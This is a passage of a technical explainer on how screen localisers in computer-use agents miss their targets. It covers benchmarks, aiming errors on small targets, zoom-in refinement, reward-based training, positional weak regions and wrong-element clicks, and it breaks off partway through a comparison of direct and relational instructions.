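# How screen localisers in computer-use agents miss: changing pages, ambiguous descriptions and the methods proposed to reduce errors

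## What a localiser does and how its misses are counted

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software much as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. People use such agents to fill in online forms, update customer records or test applications. An agent that works from screenshots needs no special connection to the software, but it must turn an intention, such as pressing Save, into a position on the screenshot. The localiser is the model that does this. It takes a screenshot and a description of an on-screen element, the target, and returns the place to act on. Most research papers call this task GUI (graphical user interface) grounding.

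A localiser misses when the location it returns falls outside the target. The measured miss rate depends on both the localiser and how researchers count misses. The usual count covers only some of the situations an agent encounters in use.

### The agent loop

An agent that works from screenshots repeats one cycle until the task ends. Its software captures the screen and sends the screenshot, with the user's task, to a planner, the model that decides the next step. The planner writes a description such as "click the Save button in the dialog". The localiser receives the same screenshot and the description, and returns a point. The software clicks there, waits for the interface to respond, and captures the screen again.

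*UI-E2I-Synth* (2025) used this arrangement to compare localisers on OSWorld, a set of 369 open-ended tasks on real operating systems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, planned every step, while different models served as the localiser. In the baseline, GPT-4o also supplied the coordinates. Using a dedicated localiser partly made up for GPT-4o's weakness at locating elements on the screen.

Agents divide planning and localising in two main ways, which *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls modular and native. A modular agent uses a general model to plan and a specially trained one to localise, while a native agent uses a single model trained on both jobs together. A modular agent can use the best available model for each job, but the two may work poorly together, for instance when the planner words its descriptions in a way that was rare in the localiser's training data.

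The strongest commercial models now do both the planning and the localising, which remain separate jobs that can each go wrong. *Learn from Move* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through their developers' computer-use tools. The model requests clicks and drags, the tool carries them out, and the model receives a new screenshot. Each episode allowed up to 12 responses, and the test software executed every action in a response unless the episode ended first. A model that puts two clicks into one response therefore chooses the second position before it sees what the first click did.

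### Forms of output

The most direct form of output is a pair of coordinates written as text, such as "x=1219, y=659", which the model generates one token (a unit of text) at a time. Some models replace the digits with dedicated position tokens. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 of these tokens, numbered 0 to 999, in a model with 4 billion parameters, so neighbouring positions on a display 3,840 pixels wide are just under 4 pixels apart. Switching back to ordinary digits lowered the model's average score on the paper's tests from 73.03 to 71.60. The drop was larger, from 61.66 to 55.98, in a second version of the model that fills in a block of tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right.

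A localiser can use attention over image patches to choose where to click, without generating coordinates. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, cuts a screenshot into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. GUI-Actor, a localiser published in 2025, scores each patch by how strongly the model's attention links it to the instruction, then clicks the region with the highest score.

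A mask is a finer-grained output, in which the localiser marks the pixels where a click would work and the software picks a point among them. *Seg2Click* (2026) compared masks with GUI-Actor on the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Masks scored 47.00% and GUI-Actor 42.20% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a hard test built from professional desktop software. Masks led by 3.5 to 6.6 points in each of the test's six software groups. The GUI-Actor figures come from its own paper, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

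With marked candidates, which papers call Set-of-Mark prompting, separate software first finds the clickable elements and draws a numbered label on each. The model answers with a number, and the software looks up the matching position. The model doesn't need to aim precisely, but it can't give a correct answer if the software failed to label the target. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue in *ScreenSpot-Pro* that an earlier web benchmark made localisation too easy by turning it into a multiple-choice question of this kind.

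Whatever form a localiser's output takes, the software ends up with one point to click. When a localiser returns a box, Li and colleagues use its centre.

### Point-in-box accuracy

To test a localiser, researchers collect screenshots, write a description of one target in each, and draw a rectangle tightly around that target. The localiser scores on an item if its point falls inside the rectangle. Suppose a test has N items, the rectangle for item i runs from left(i) to right(i) and from top(i) to bottom(i), and the localiser returns the point (x(i), y(i)). Then:

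hit(i) = 1 if left(i) < x(i) < right(i) and top(i) < y(i) < bottom(i); otherwise hit(i) = 0

point-in-box accuracy = (hit(1) + hit(2) + … + hit(N)) / N

If a Save button spans pixels 1200 to 1238 horizontally and 640 to 678 vertically, a localiser that returns its centre, (1219, 659), scores 1. A point two pixels past the right edge, (1240, 659), scores 0, as would a point in the opposite corner of the screen. The score also doesn't depend on what lies under the wrong point, so a click on blank space beside Save and a click on Delete each count as one miss, although the consequences for a user would differ.

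Small choices in the scoring script can change the result considerably. *Bel* (2026) requires the click to lie strictly inside the box, so a click exactly on the edge counts as a miss. Its script, taken from an earlier project named GUI-R1, checks only the point, not the action name. Qwen2.5-VL-3B often copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of naming an action, and its answers still counted as clicks. In the *Bel* run, this model scored 13.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, close to the 14.1% in GUI-R1's own results. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same benchmark under its own protocol and reported 25.9%. The difference presumably comes from the prompt, the image size or the way the script extracts the point.

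Mismatched coordinate systems cause a cruder version of the problem. *PointerBench* (2026), a fine-grained pointing test, gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview an average of 0.2 out of 100. It used the raw outputs of the newly tested Gemini models without converting between coordinate frames. Such a model is unlikely to find only one target in 500, so its answers were probably on a different scale from the one the script assumed. Very low scores for otherwise capable models are generally a reason to suspect this kind of error.

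### The standard tests

Cheng and colleagues released ScreenSpot in 2024. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), it has 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens, and its successor, ScreenSpot-v2, has the same number, with errors corrected and targets annotated again. Li and colleagues criticise ScreenSpot because its images are cropped from full screens, which makes the targets look large. The average target covers 2.01% of the image.

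Li and colleagues responded with ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. They come from 23 applications in five industries, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Visual Studio Code, plus routine tasks on Windows, macOS and Linux. The team recruited people with at least five years' experience of the software and had them do their normal work while a capture tool ran in the background. When an expert pressed a keyboard shortcut, the tool froze the screen, and the expert drew the box and wrote the instruction while they still remembered the purpose of the click. The team preferred displays above 1920 × 1080, switched off monitor scaling, and let images from two-monitor desks span both screens. At least two annotators then reviewed every item. Text labels make up 62.6% of the targets and icons the rest, and a target counts as an icon only if it carries no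 text.

The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screenshot. On a 1920 × 1080 display, that would be a square about 38 pixels on a side, the size of the Save button in the example above. The average target in ScreenSpot covers 2.01%, which would be a square about 204 pixels on a side on the same display.

The benchmark's official leaderboard page, ScreenSpot-Pro (2025), reports micro-averages, which weight every item equally. MATLAB has 93 items and Adobe Illustrator has 31, so a localiser's accuracy on MATLAB affects the average three times as much as its accuracy on Illustrator.

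OSWorld-G uses screenshots closer to what an agent sees in use. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) took them from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld, at 720p and 1080p, and annotated 564 of them, each of which took about half an hour of human work. The items cover 32 types of interface element and include precise tasks such as placing a cursor for text editing. Each item also has a second, rephrased instruction that a person could follow without knowing the software. Researchers often report results on the rephrased set separately, as OSWorld-G-R.

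Recent papers also often use two other tests, MMBench-GUI and UI-Vision. *GroundGUI* (2026) describes the second level of MMBench-GUI as a test of more complex instructions, where matching a name to a label is not enough. UI-Vision is a desktop test that is hard for small models. The 4-billion-parameter localiser that Shi and colleagues trained scores 93.9% on ScreenSpot-v2, 87.5% on MMBench-GUI's second level and 66.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but only 46.6% on UI-Vision.

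### Best scores, 2025 and 2026

When ScreenSpot-Pro appeared in January 2025, the best existing localiser, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9% on it. Li and colleagues raised that to 48.1% without further training by having GPT-4o propose likely regions, which the same localiser then searched in enlarged crops. This was an early case of zoom-in refinement. *MHVF* (2026) collects later published results, the highest of which is 87.9%, for GPT-5.5 with step-by-step cropping.

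General models have since passed that figure without any cropping tool. OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model at 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro with no tools, against 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yu and colleagues independently measured GPT-6 Astra at 93.17%, the highest score reported by late 2026. That is 1,473 hits and 108 misses on 1,581 items. The two measurements differ by seven or eight items, well within chance variation for a test of this size.

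| Test | Items | Screens sampled | GPT-6 Astra | GroundAnything (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | Mobile, desktop and web | 97.88% | 95.60% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | Full screens of professional software | 93.17% | 75.96% |
| OSWorld-G | 564 | Screens from earlier agents' runs | 86.70% | 81.21% |

*GroundingPI* (2026), which reports the same GPT-6 Astra scores, warns that a near-perfect result on ScreenSpot-v2 does not mean that localisation in general is solved. A developer who wants a fast, cheap localiser that runs on local hardware will probably choose a model about as small as the one in the last column, which misses roughly one target in four on professional software. The small model's results also depend on more than its output form. A sister version with the same coordinate tokens, which writes its answer from left to right, scored 65.34% on ScreenSpot-Pro,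 more than ten points lower.

Harder tests have appeared, including *PointerBench*, published in October 2026. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on it with an average of 83.2, scoring 97.6 on the spreadsheet part and 69.6 on the text part.

### What a high score leaves out

Each item in ScreenSpot-Pro consists of one still screenshot, one instruction and one target in a fixed position, so the screen does not change while the localiser works. A real page may finish loading, shift its buttons or open a dialog between the capture and the click. This results in a stale action, one that was right for the screenshot but is wrong for the screen at the time of the click. Point-in-box accuracy on still images cannot measure these errors.

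Testing each target with only one wording hides another source of error, the model's sensitivity to phrasing. Shi and colleagues took the 564 OSWorld-G targets and paired each rephrased instruction with three further versions. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and people checked that they kept the same meaning. Qwen3-VL-4B, the model they started from, hit 65.3% of the targets with the original wording, 73.4% with at least one of the four wordings, and 56.0% with all four. The outcome therefore depended on the wording for 17.4% of the targets. In a working agent, the planner writes the instruction and may word the same step differently from one run to the next.

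The fixed position matters for a similar reason. If a Save button is at the bottom right of the test image, as it is in thousands of training images, a hit may mean that the localiser matched the description to the button, or only that it has learned where such buttons usually are. One screenshot isn't enough to tell which, so researchers have to move the element or change the description and run the localiser again.

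Li and colleagues also checked that each instruction fits exactly one element and rewrote those that did not. This makes the scoring fair, but it also means that a localiser loses no points by always choosing a location. It never needs refusal, the answer that no element on the screen fits the description. In an agent, however, a planner can describe a button that is further down the page and not on the screen, or "the Edit link" on a page with twelve of them.

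### From one click to a whole task

Estimating task success from single-click accuracy requires assumptions about how misses combine. The simplest calculation assumes that a task needs n clicks, that each lands with probability p independently of the others, and that one miss makes the task fail. The chance of success is then p^n. At 90% accuracy per click, a ten-click task succeeds about 35% of the time. At GPT-6 Astra's 93.17%, the figure is about 49%. To complete 90% of ten-click tasks, a localiser would need to land almost 99% of its clicks.

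The last assumption is the doubtful one, because an agent sees a new screenshot after it acts and can click again if the dialog is still open. Let r be the chance that the agent notices a miss and repairs it. Each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × r. If p is 90% and r is 50%, a step succeeds 95% of the time and ten steps in a row all succeed about 60% of the time. If r is 90% with the same localiser, all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time.

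Published results fit the view that agents can recover from some misses. In tests by Shi and colleagues, an agent with GPT-4o as planner and Qwen3-VL-4B as localiser completed 40.2% of OSWorld tasks within a limit of 50 steps, although the localiser hit only 65.3% of the OSWorld-G-R targets. If a typical task took ten clicks and no miss could be repaired, that hit rate would give a success rate of about 1.4%. The comparison is rough, since benchmark targets may be harder than the ones an agent usually needs, and an agent can often type or use a keyboard shortcut instead of clicking. Still, the gap is too wide for the no-recovery formula to be a good description.

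Recovering from a miss takes time. Wang and colleagues found that agents take many unnecessary steps even in tasks they complete, and they list inaccurate localisation among the causes, alongside poor planning and a limited set of actions. At 90% accuracy, a task that needs 10 clicks takes only about 11 on average if each retry is as likely to land as the first attempt. Retries are often less likely to land, because a localiser that always picks its most probable answer will return the same wrong point for the same screenshot and description. A retry then helps only if the screen has changed or the planner words the request differently. Some misses allow no retry, such as a click that sends an unfinished email. Others go unnoticed, as when the agent types an address into the wrong field and moves on.

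The harm from a miss depends on its cause. Researchers have offered five explanations for why localisers click in the wrong place: poor aim at small targets, descriptions that the localiser matches to the wrong element, descriptions that fit several elements, targets missing from the screenshot, and pages that change before the click lands.

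## Small targets and imprecise aim

Poor aim is the simplest of the five explanations. The localiser matches the description to the correct element but returns a point a few pixels outside it. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the description fixed and change only how large the target looks or where it sits, so the wording cannot explain any change in accuracy.

### How image reduction multiplies an error

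Vision-language models limit the size of the images they process, so a large screenshot usually shrinks before the model works on it. Li and colleagues give two examples from early models: UGround accepted images up to 1,344 × 1,344 pixels, and QwenVL worked at 448 × 448. Suppose that a screen is 3,840 pixels wide, the model's limit is 1,568 pixels, and the target is a button 24 pixels wide. Then:

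reduction factor = 1568 / 3840 ≈ 0.41

button width in the reduced image = 24 × 0.41 ≈ 10 pixels

error of 5 pixels in the reduced image = 5 / 0.41 ≈ 12 pixels on the real screen

The button's edge is 12 pixels from its centre at full size. If a localiser aims for the centre but errs by 5 pixels in the reduced screenshot, the click lands on the edge or just past it. The same 5-pixel error in a full-size screenshot would leave the click 7 pixels inside the button.

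The reduced image also has less detail. Most versions of the mask-predicting localiser *Seg2Click* build on the Qwen3.5 model family, which turns each 32-pixel square of the image into one token. A 10-pixel button fills less than a tenth of that square, so its token also represents whatever surrounds the button, often another control.

Accuracy falls as targets shrink. The table below groups the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro targets by the share of the screenshot they cover. A square 24-pixel button on a 3,840 × 2,160 screen would cover about 0.007%, which puts it in the smallest group.

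| Share of the screenshot | Targets | Seg2Click, 0.8 billion parameters | Seg2Click, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01% | 259 | 9.27% | 23.17% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,062 | 46.33% | 58.10% |
| Over 0.1% | 260 | 70.77% | 75.38% |

Small target size can't explain every miss in the table. The larger model misses about one in four targets that cover more than 0.1% of the screen. On a 1,920 × 1,080 screen, a square target covering 0.1% would be about 45 pixels on a side. An error of a few pixels would rarely move a click off a button that big, so most of those misses probably have another cause.

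### Right region, wrong point

The most direct evidence for poor aim comes from measurements inside the model. In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-4B, which passes its input through a stack of layers before it writes an answer. At each layer, they measured how strongly the instruction responded to each part of the screenshot and picked out the regions with the strongest response.

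On ScreenSpot-Pro, one of the top five regions at the best layer covered the target for 93.5% of items, but only 53.1% of the final clicks hit the target. On the desktop test UI-Vision, the figures were 85.1% and 24.9%. Averaged over four tests, the single strongest region covered the target 69.0% of the time at its peak in the middle layers, but only 14.0% of the time at the last layer.

The team then showed that these regions influence the click. When they increased the model's attention to the selected regions, accuracy rose on all four tests, by up to 2.2 points. Increasing attention to the same number of randomly chosen patches had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy by up to 1.1 points.

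These results don't show that aim explains the whole gap between 93.5% and 53.1%. Five highlighted regions may include the target and four similar buttons, and the model still has to choose between them. Covering a target is also easier than placing a point inside it, since a region can be larger than the button. And if the model had picked the right element and only lost precision while writing the coordinates, one might expect the extra attention to recover more than 2.2 points.

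A second look at an enlarged crop gives a better idea of how much aim matters, because the description stays the same. When Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-4B, its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 53.1% to 63.1%, which removed about a fifth of its misses. On UI-Vision, accuracy rose only from 24.8% to 26.8%. This is a rough measure, since cropping also removes distracting elements and makes small icons legible. Still, it suggests that aim matters a good deal on very large screens with tiny targets, and much less on UI-Vision, where many instructions describe an element by its function or position.

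### Zoom-in refinement

Cropping avoids the loss of detail caused by shrinking the screenshot. If the software cuts out a piece 1,280 pixels wide, the piece fits under the 1,568-pixel limit at full size. The button is 24 pixels wide again, and a 5-pixel error in the crop is still 5 pixels on the screen. The hard part is choosing which piece to cut.

The simplest method that Li and colleagues tested, ReGround, crops around the localiser's first guess and runs the localiser again. A crop 1,024 pixels square contains the target if the first guess is within about 500 pixels of it in each direction, a margin of error about 40 times larger than a 24-pixel button allows. ReGround raised OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 40.2%. With 512-pixel crops, accuracy was only 25.1%, presumably because they leave out useful context. Another localiser, UGround, did best with 768-pixel crops,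 so the best size varies by model.

ScreenSeekeR, the team's more elaborate method, uses a planner to decide where to look:

1. GPT-4o reads the instruction and the screenshot. It names areas that probably contain the target, and elements likely to be near it. A "new" button, for example, is often close to a "delete" button.
2. The localiser finds a box on the screen for each of these phrases. The software expands small boxes into larger candidate areas, so that a slightly misplaced box still takes in the target.
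3. The software scores each candidate. Every box whose centre falls inside the candidate adds exp(−((x − 0.5)² + (y − 0.5)²) / (2 × 0.3²)), where x and y give the position of the box's centre across and down the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. A box in the exact centre adds 1, and a box at the middle of one side adds about 0.25. Where two candidates overlap heavily, the software keeps the one with the higher score.
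4. The software crops the best candidate and repeats the procedure inside it. Once a crop is small enough, with a threshold of 1,280 pixels, the localiser looks for the target itself and GPT-4o checks the answer.
5. If GPT-4o rejects the answer, the search moves to the next candidate. It ends when GPT-4o accepts an answer or the search reaches its maximum depth.

With this search, OS-Atlas-7B reached 48.1% in early 2025, about 2.5 times its unaided score. GPT-4o scored only 0.8% when it had to give coordinates itself, so a model with very poor aim can still be useful for choosing where to look. ReGround, which has no planner, achieved 21.3 of the 29.2 points gained, so most of the improvement came from enlargement alone.

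ScreenSeekeR raised accuracy on text targets from 28.1% to 64.1%, but accuracy on icons only from 4.0% to 22.4%. Enlarging an unfamiliar icon doesn't show what it does, so enlargement helps most when the localiser can already recognise the target.

Zoom-in refinement slows an agent down. ScreenSeekeR needs planner calls at every level of its search, as well as calls to the localiser. Even a plain second pass adds time. In tests by Liu and colleagues on a single GPU, it made each prediction take 1.56 to 1.94 times as long, although it ran only when a trigger called for it. These delays add up when an agent clicks dozens of times in a task.

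The second cost is that a bad crop makes success impossible. The accuracy of a two-pass method is

accuracy = P(crop contains the target) × P(hit, given that it does)

If 85% of crops contain the target and the localiser hits the target in 80% of those crops, overall accuracy is 68%, and better aim in the second pass can't raise it above 85%. Li and colleagues show a crop that misses the target for the instruction "delete file or folder". The first guess was far off, so ReGround cropped the wrong part of the screen and chose a file tab in a Visual Studio Code window in the background. ScreenSeekeR, which uses a planner, found the open Explorer window first, then its action bar, then the button. A planner can make bad crops less likely, but some will still occur.

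### Better aim in one pass

Liu and colleagues designed InnerZoom to get the benefit of a second look at the screenshot without running the model twice. It keeps the signal about which regions matter from fading in the later layers. At layer 19, the model scores the screenshot against the instruction and selects the strongest regions. It then retrieves detailed image features for those regions from before neighbouring patches are merged into coarser tokens. Two small memory vectors hold this detail, which layers 20, 23, 26 and 29 update and feed back into the computation of the coordinates.

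The table compares three versions of a 4-billion-parameter localiser. Times are relative to the first row and shown as the range over four tests.

| Version | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained baseline | 62.6% | 58.3% | 34.0% | 1 |
| Baseline with a zoomed second pass | 67.3% | 62.8% | 36.4% | 1.56 to 1.94 |
| InnerZoom | 66.2% | 64.7% | 40.2% | 1.18 to 1.27 |

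InnerZoom beats the second pass on OSWorld-G and UI-Vision but not on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the 2-billion-parameter version also trails, at 53.5% against 56.2%. Liu and colleagues think the cause is ScreenSpot-Pro's very wide two-monitor screenshots. That fits the arithmetic above, because InnerZoom can only reuse detail that survived the reduction, while a crop restores pixels lost in it. The single pass looks like the better choice for an agent on an ordinary laptop screen, but cropping still has an advantage on a 4K or two-monitor desktop.

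*Seg2Click* uses a decoder that scores every pixel within each 32-pixel square separately, so it can distinguish a button from a neighbour that shares the same token. The software keeps pixels that score at least 0.5, finds the largest connected patch of them, and clicks its centroid (the average position of its pixels). Scoring the pixels and finding the click point took about 64 milliseconds per ScreenSpot-Pro item, roughly 8% of the total running time.

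The gain from the mask itself is small. With the same 0.8-billion-parameter model and training data, the mask version scored 44.28% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 42.76% for a version that writes coordinates. The difference is 24 of 1,581 items, and another training run might well change it.

The mask method can also miss because the mask covers more than the target. When the mask spills from one paragraph-alignment button onto the next, the centroid shifts towards the second button, and a mask that covers two equal, touching buttons would put the click on the line between them. *Seg2Click* has similar examples with layer controls and colour swatches. In another example, the mask covered a radio button and its label, and the click fell on the label. The test counted this as a miss, although clicking the label selects the button in many programs.

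### Training with a reward for hits

Training for most earlier localisers penalised any difference between the coordinates the model wrote and the annotated centre of the target. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GTA1*, argue that this fits the task badly because a click anywhere inside the element works. On the 24-pixel button, a click 5 pixels left of centre would succeed, but centre-point training counts it as an error.

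GTA1 uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers for the same screenshot and instruction. An answer earns 1 if its point falls inside the target's box and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm then compares the answers within the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers hit the target, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each hit gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58, so training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely. If all eight miss, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the item. The method can therefore improve a localiser's aim at targets it already hits some of the time, but it helps little with an icon the localiser never finds.

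Animations and slow rendering had left some target boxes in public training data misaligned with the screenshots, so a reward based on those boxes would favour clicks on the wrong spot. Yang and colleagues ran a separate element detector over the screenshots and discarded items whose box matched no detected element.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro with this reward alone. An extra reward for writing out its reasoning first lowered the score to 46.9%, and an extra reward for predicting the target's whole box lowered it to 42.2%. These comparisons support the simple reward over more elaborate ones, but they are weaker evidence against centre-point training because they compare rewards only with one another. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 63.6%. Hit-or-miss rewards have since become common, and Liu and colleagues use one in the final stage of training InnerZoom.

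*V2P* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes how GUI-Actor, a localiser that scores image patches by attention, is trained. GUI-Actor's training treated all patches within an element's box alike, and on small elements the attention tended to drift towards the edges, where a slight error is enough to miss. *V2P* trains attention to follow a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the element's centre and narrows for smaller elements, and it penalises attention outside the box. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 44.6% for GUI-Actor at the same size. Without the bell-shaped target, the score fell by 5.0 percentage points.

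The two findings are compatible. A localiser whose answers scatter by a few pixels will earn the hit-or-miss reward most often if it aims for the middle of the target, so this reward also favours the centre. But it doesn't penalise a click that lands slightly to one side.

### Weak regions of the screen

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested in *SCREENHAYSTACK* whether a localiser's aim depends on where the target is on the screen. They used ten real screenshots, each 3,360 × 1,924 pixels, and three icons (a red star, a red circle marked "OK" and a clock with a text label). They placed each icon in every cell of a 40 by 40 grid on each screenshot, for a total of 48,000 probes. The instruction for each icon never changed, so any pattern across the grid comes mainly from position.

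All five localisers had weak regions, which the paper calls blind zones, and these differed between models. Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle of the screen. GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B were less reliable towards the right, and UI-Venus-Ground-7B had a narrow vertical weak strip. Larger models were not necessarily more consistent across the screen. Accuracy fell below 80% in 8% of the grid cells for Qwen3-VL-8B and in 46% for Qwen3-VL-32B, which hit only 19.46% of the icons in its weak cells.

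The maps also predict misses on real tasks. For each model, the team marked the worst 20% of cells and compared ScreenSpot-Pro targets inside and outside that area.

| Localiser | Outside weak regions | Inside weak regions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.9% | 36.8% | 16.1 points |
| GTA1-7B | 49.0% | 34.7% | 14.3 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.9% | 30.6% | 10.3 points |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 50.7% | 41.9% | 8.8 points |
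| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.7% | 47.6% | 7.1 points |

The average difference is 11.3 points, but some of it may arise because toolbars full of tiny icons happen to sit in the weak regions. To test this, the team moved the targets by shifting the whole screenshot, so that pixels pushed off one side reappeared on the opposite side, and adjusted the target's box to match. Moving targets into a weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1 points. Shifts that left a target on the same side of the boundary changed accuracy by less than one point on average. These control shifts made screenshots look just as odd, so the oddness can't explain the result.

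This matters for pages that rearrange themselves. When a user narrows a browser window, a menu may wrap onto a second line and push everything else down. A notification banner 48 pixels tall would move the content below it by one row of the test grid. The Save button would look the same and the planner would describe it in the same words, but the button might now lie in a weak region. For the five models tested, that would cut accuracy from about 50% to about 32% on targets like those in ScreenSpot-Pro. Taking another screenshot would not help, because this can happen even with a fresh one. A developer who tests an agent at a single window size may never see the problem. Scrolling before a second attempt may help, since it changes the target's position and may move it out of the weak region.

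Li, Sun and colleagues suspect that gaps in the training data make models weaker in some regions of the screen. Menus and toolbars occupy some parts of the screen far more often than others, so a model gets little practice elsewhere. In a controlled test, they fine-tuned models on synthetic examples with certain target positions removed. Removing only a range of horizontal or vertical positions had a limited effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 94.40% and 95.30% respectively. Removing a two-dimensional patch of the screen cut its score to 77.40%. Gaps in the data can therefore produce weak regions, but the test doesn't prove that they did so in the commercial and open models, whose full training data is not public.

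Two other possible explanations had little support. Targets near the boundaries between image tokens were harder for Qwen3-VL-8B but not for Qwen3-VL-32B. Within Qwen3-VL-8B's weak regions, misses went in many directions, so a fixed correction to its coordinates would not repair them.

The proposed fix is to create extra training examples by cropping and padding screenshots so that their targets fall in regions where the model is weak. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.28% on ScreenSpot-Pro before fine-tuning and 59.45% after training on Click-100k, a public set of about 101,000 examples. Adding the targeted examples raised the score to 61.47%, while adding the same number of randomly shifted examples instead raised it to 60.38%. Only about one point of the roughly two-point gain therefore came from choosing the positions carefully.

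A modest gain is expected from the earlier numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score before fine-tuning and its scores inside and outside the weak regions imply that about 16% of ScreenSpot-Pro targets lie in those regions. Closing the 16.1-point gap between the inside and outside scores would add about 2.6 points to the overall score. Weak regions therefore explain few of the misses on a fixed test, though they can determine whether the model hits a particular button after a page has shifted.

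### Cells, edges and text positions

The strongest general models can now hit most ordinary small buttons. GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets average 0.07% of the screen. The strongest models' remaining aiming problems involve much thinner targets, which *PointerBench* tests directly. Its 1,500 items are split equally between spreadsheets, text documents and professional applications. Every image is 1,024 × 768 pixels and goes to the model at that size, so the misses can't come from detail lost in shrinking a large screenshot.

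The spreadsheet items include whole cells and the boundaries a user drags to resize a row or column, which may be only 1 to 3 pixels thick. The text items include whole words, single characters and caret positions (the gaps where a click places the typing cursor).

| Target | Items | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet cell | 170 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
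| Spreadsheet edge | 116 | 91.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Word | 112 | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Single character | 27 | 70.4% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| Caret position | 187 | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% |

All three models find cells almost perfectly and lose accuracy as the target gets thinner. Fable 5 hit 78.1% of the handles for resizing rows, which is below its total for edges. In text, no general model passed 50% on carets immediately before, after or between words, although all of them did better at the start of a line. The single-character scores are rough because there were only 27 items. The small specialised localisers did much worse. UI-Venus-2-9B hit 52.7% of words, 25.7% of carets and 11.1% of characters.

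When a model can find a word but not the gap beside it, the likely cause is imprecise aim. If an agent editing a document puts the text cursor in the wrong place, the mistake is easy to overlook, because no error message appears and the agent types the next sentence there. It can often avoid this by moving the cursor with the keyboard.

Some of this imprecision goes away when models reason before they answer. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 51.6% on *PointerBench* with reasoning switched off and 72.7% with a medium reasoning allowance, and its spreadsheet score rose from 58.8% to 92.0%. The images were the same, so they gave the model enough detail to find many of the targets it missed without reasoning. Reasoning doesn't help every localiser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with a low allowance than with none, and in the GTA1 experiments, rewarding written reasoning lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro.

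Imprecise aim does not seem to explain every miss on the professional applications in *PointerBench*. Fable 5 hit 92.9% of the text targets there and 71.1% of the icons. Across the four leading models, icons made up 38.0% of the items and 57.3% of the failures. Some icons may be smaller than the text targets, which would explain part of the difference, but a localiser can also choose the exact centre of the wrong icon.

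## Descriptions tied to the wrong element

A localiser can click precisely on the wrong element. This can happen when it matches the words and shapes in a description to similar ones on the screen without working out which element the description means. Such a localiser would do well on "click Submit", because the word is on the button, but badly on "click the button above Email", where the only word it can match belongs to a different element.

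### Where wrong clicks land

In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 161,640 predictions from ten models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five datasets, and used an element detector to find what lay under each wrong click. Depending on the dataset, about 74% to 88% of the misses hit another interface element, compared with about 23% to 39% for random clicks. This suggests that poor aim is not the main fault, since it would leave many misses on the blank space around the target.

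The team drew a rectangle around each target, three times its width and height. Clicks on elements outside that rectangle were the largest group of misses for every model on every dataset. Slips of a few pixels onto a neighbouring button don't explain most of these misses. In 55% to 79% of the items that at least two models missed, more than one model clicked the same wrong element. Random scatter would rarely produce that much agreement.

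Some of these clicks were acceptable, because the annotation was wrong or a second element also fitted the description. The team gave 500 of the wrong-element clicks to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which labelled the annotated target as the only match in 94% of cases, so the correction for acceptable clicks is small.

### One target, two descriptions

A cleaner test keeps the screen and the target the same and changes only the description. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) does this with 390 single steps from Mind2Web, a collection of saved web pages with recorded user actions. For each step, software wrote a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". To write the relational instruction, it found the interactive element nearest to the target, worked out whether the target was above, below, left or right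 of it, and filled in a template.

The three models tested are Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models built on it, so differences between them come from later training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B adds about 50 billion tokens of training focused on interfaces. GTA1-7B builds on UI-TARS-1.5-7B with training that rewards the model based on whether it hits or misses the target. The table averages runs with and without written reasoning.

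| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | Direct instructions | Relational instructions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8% | 86.9% | 45.0% | 42 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56 points |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4% | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27 points |

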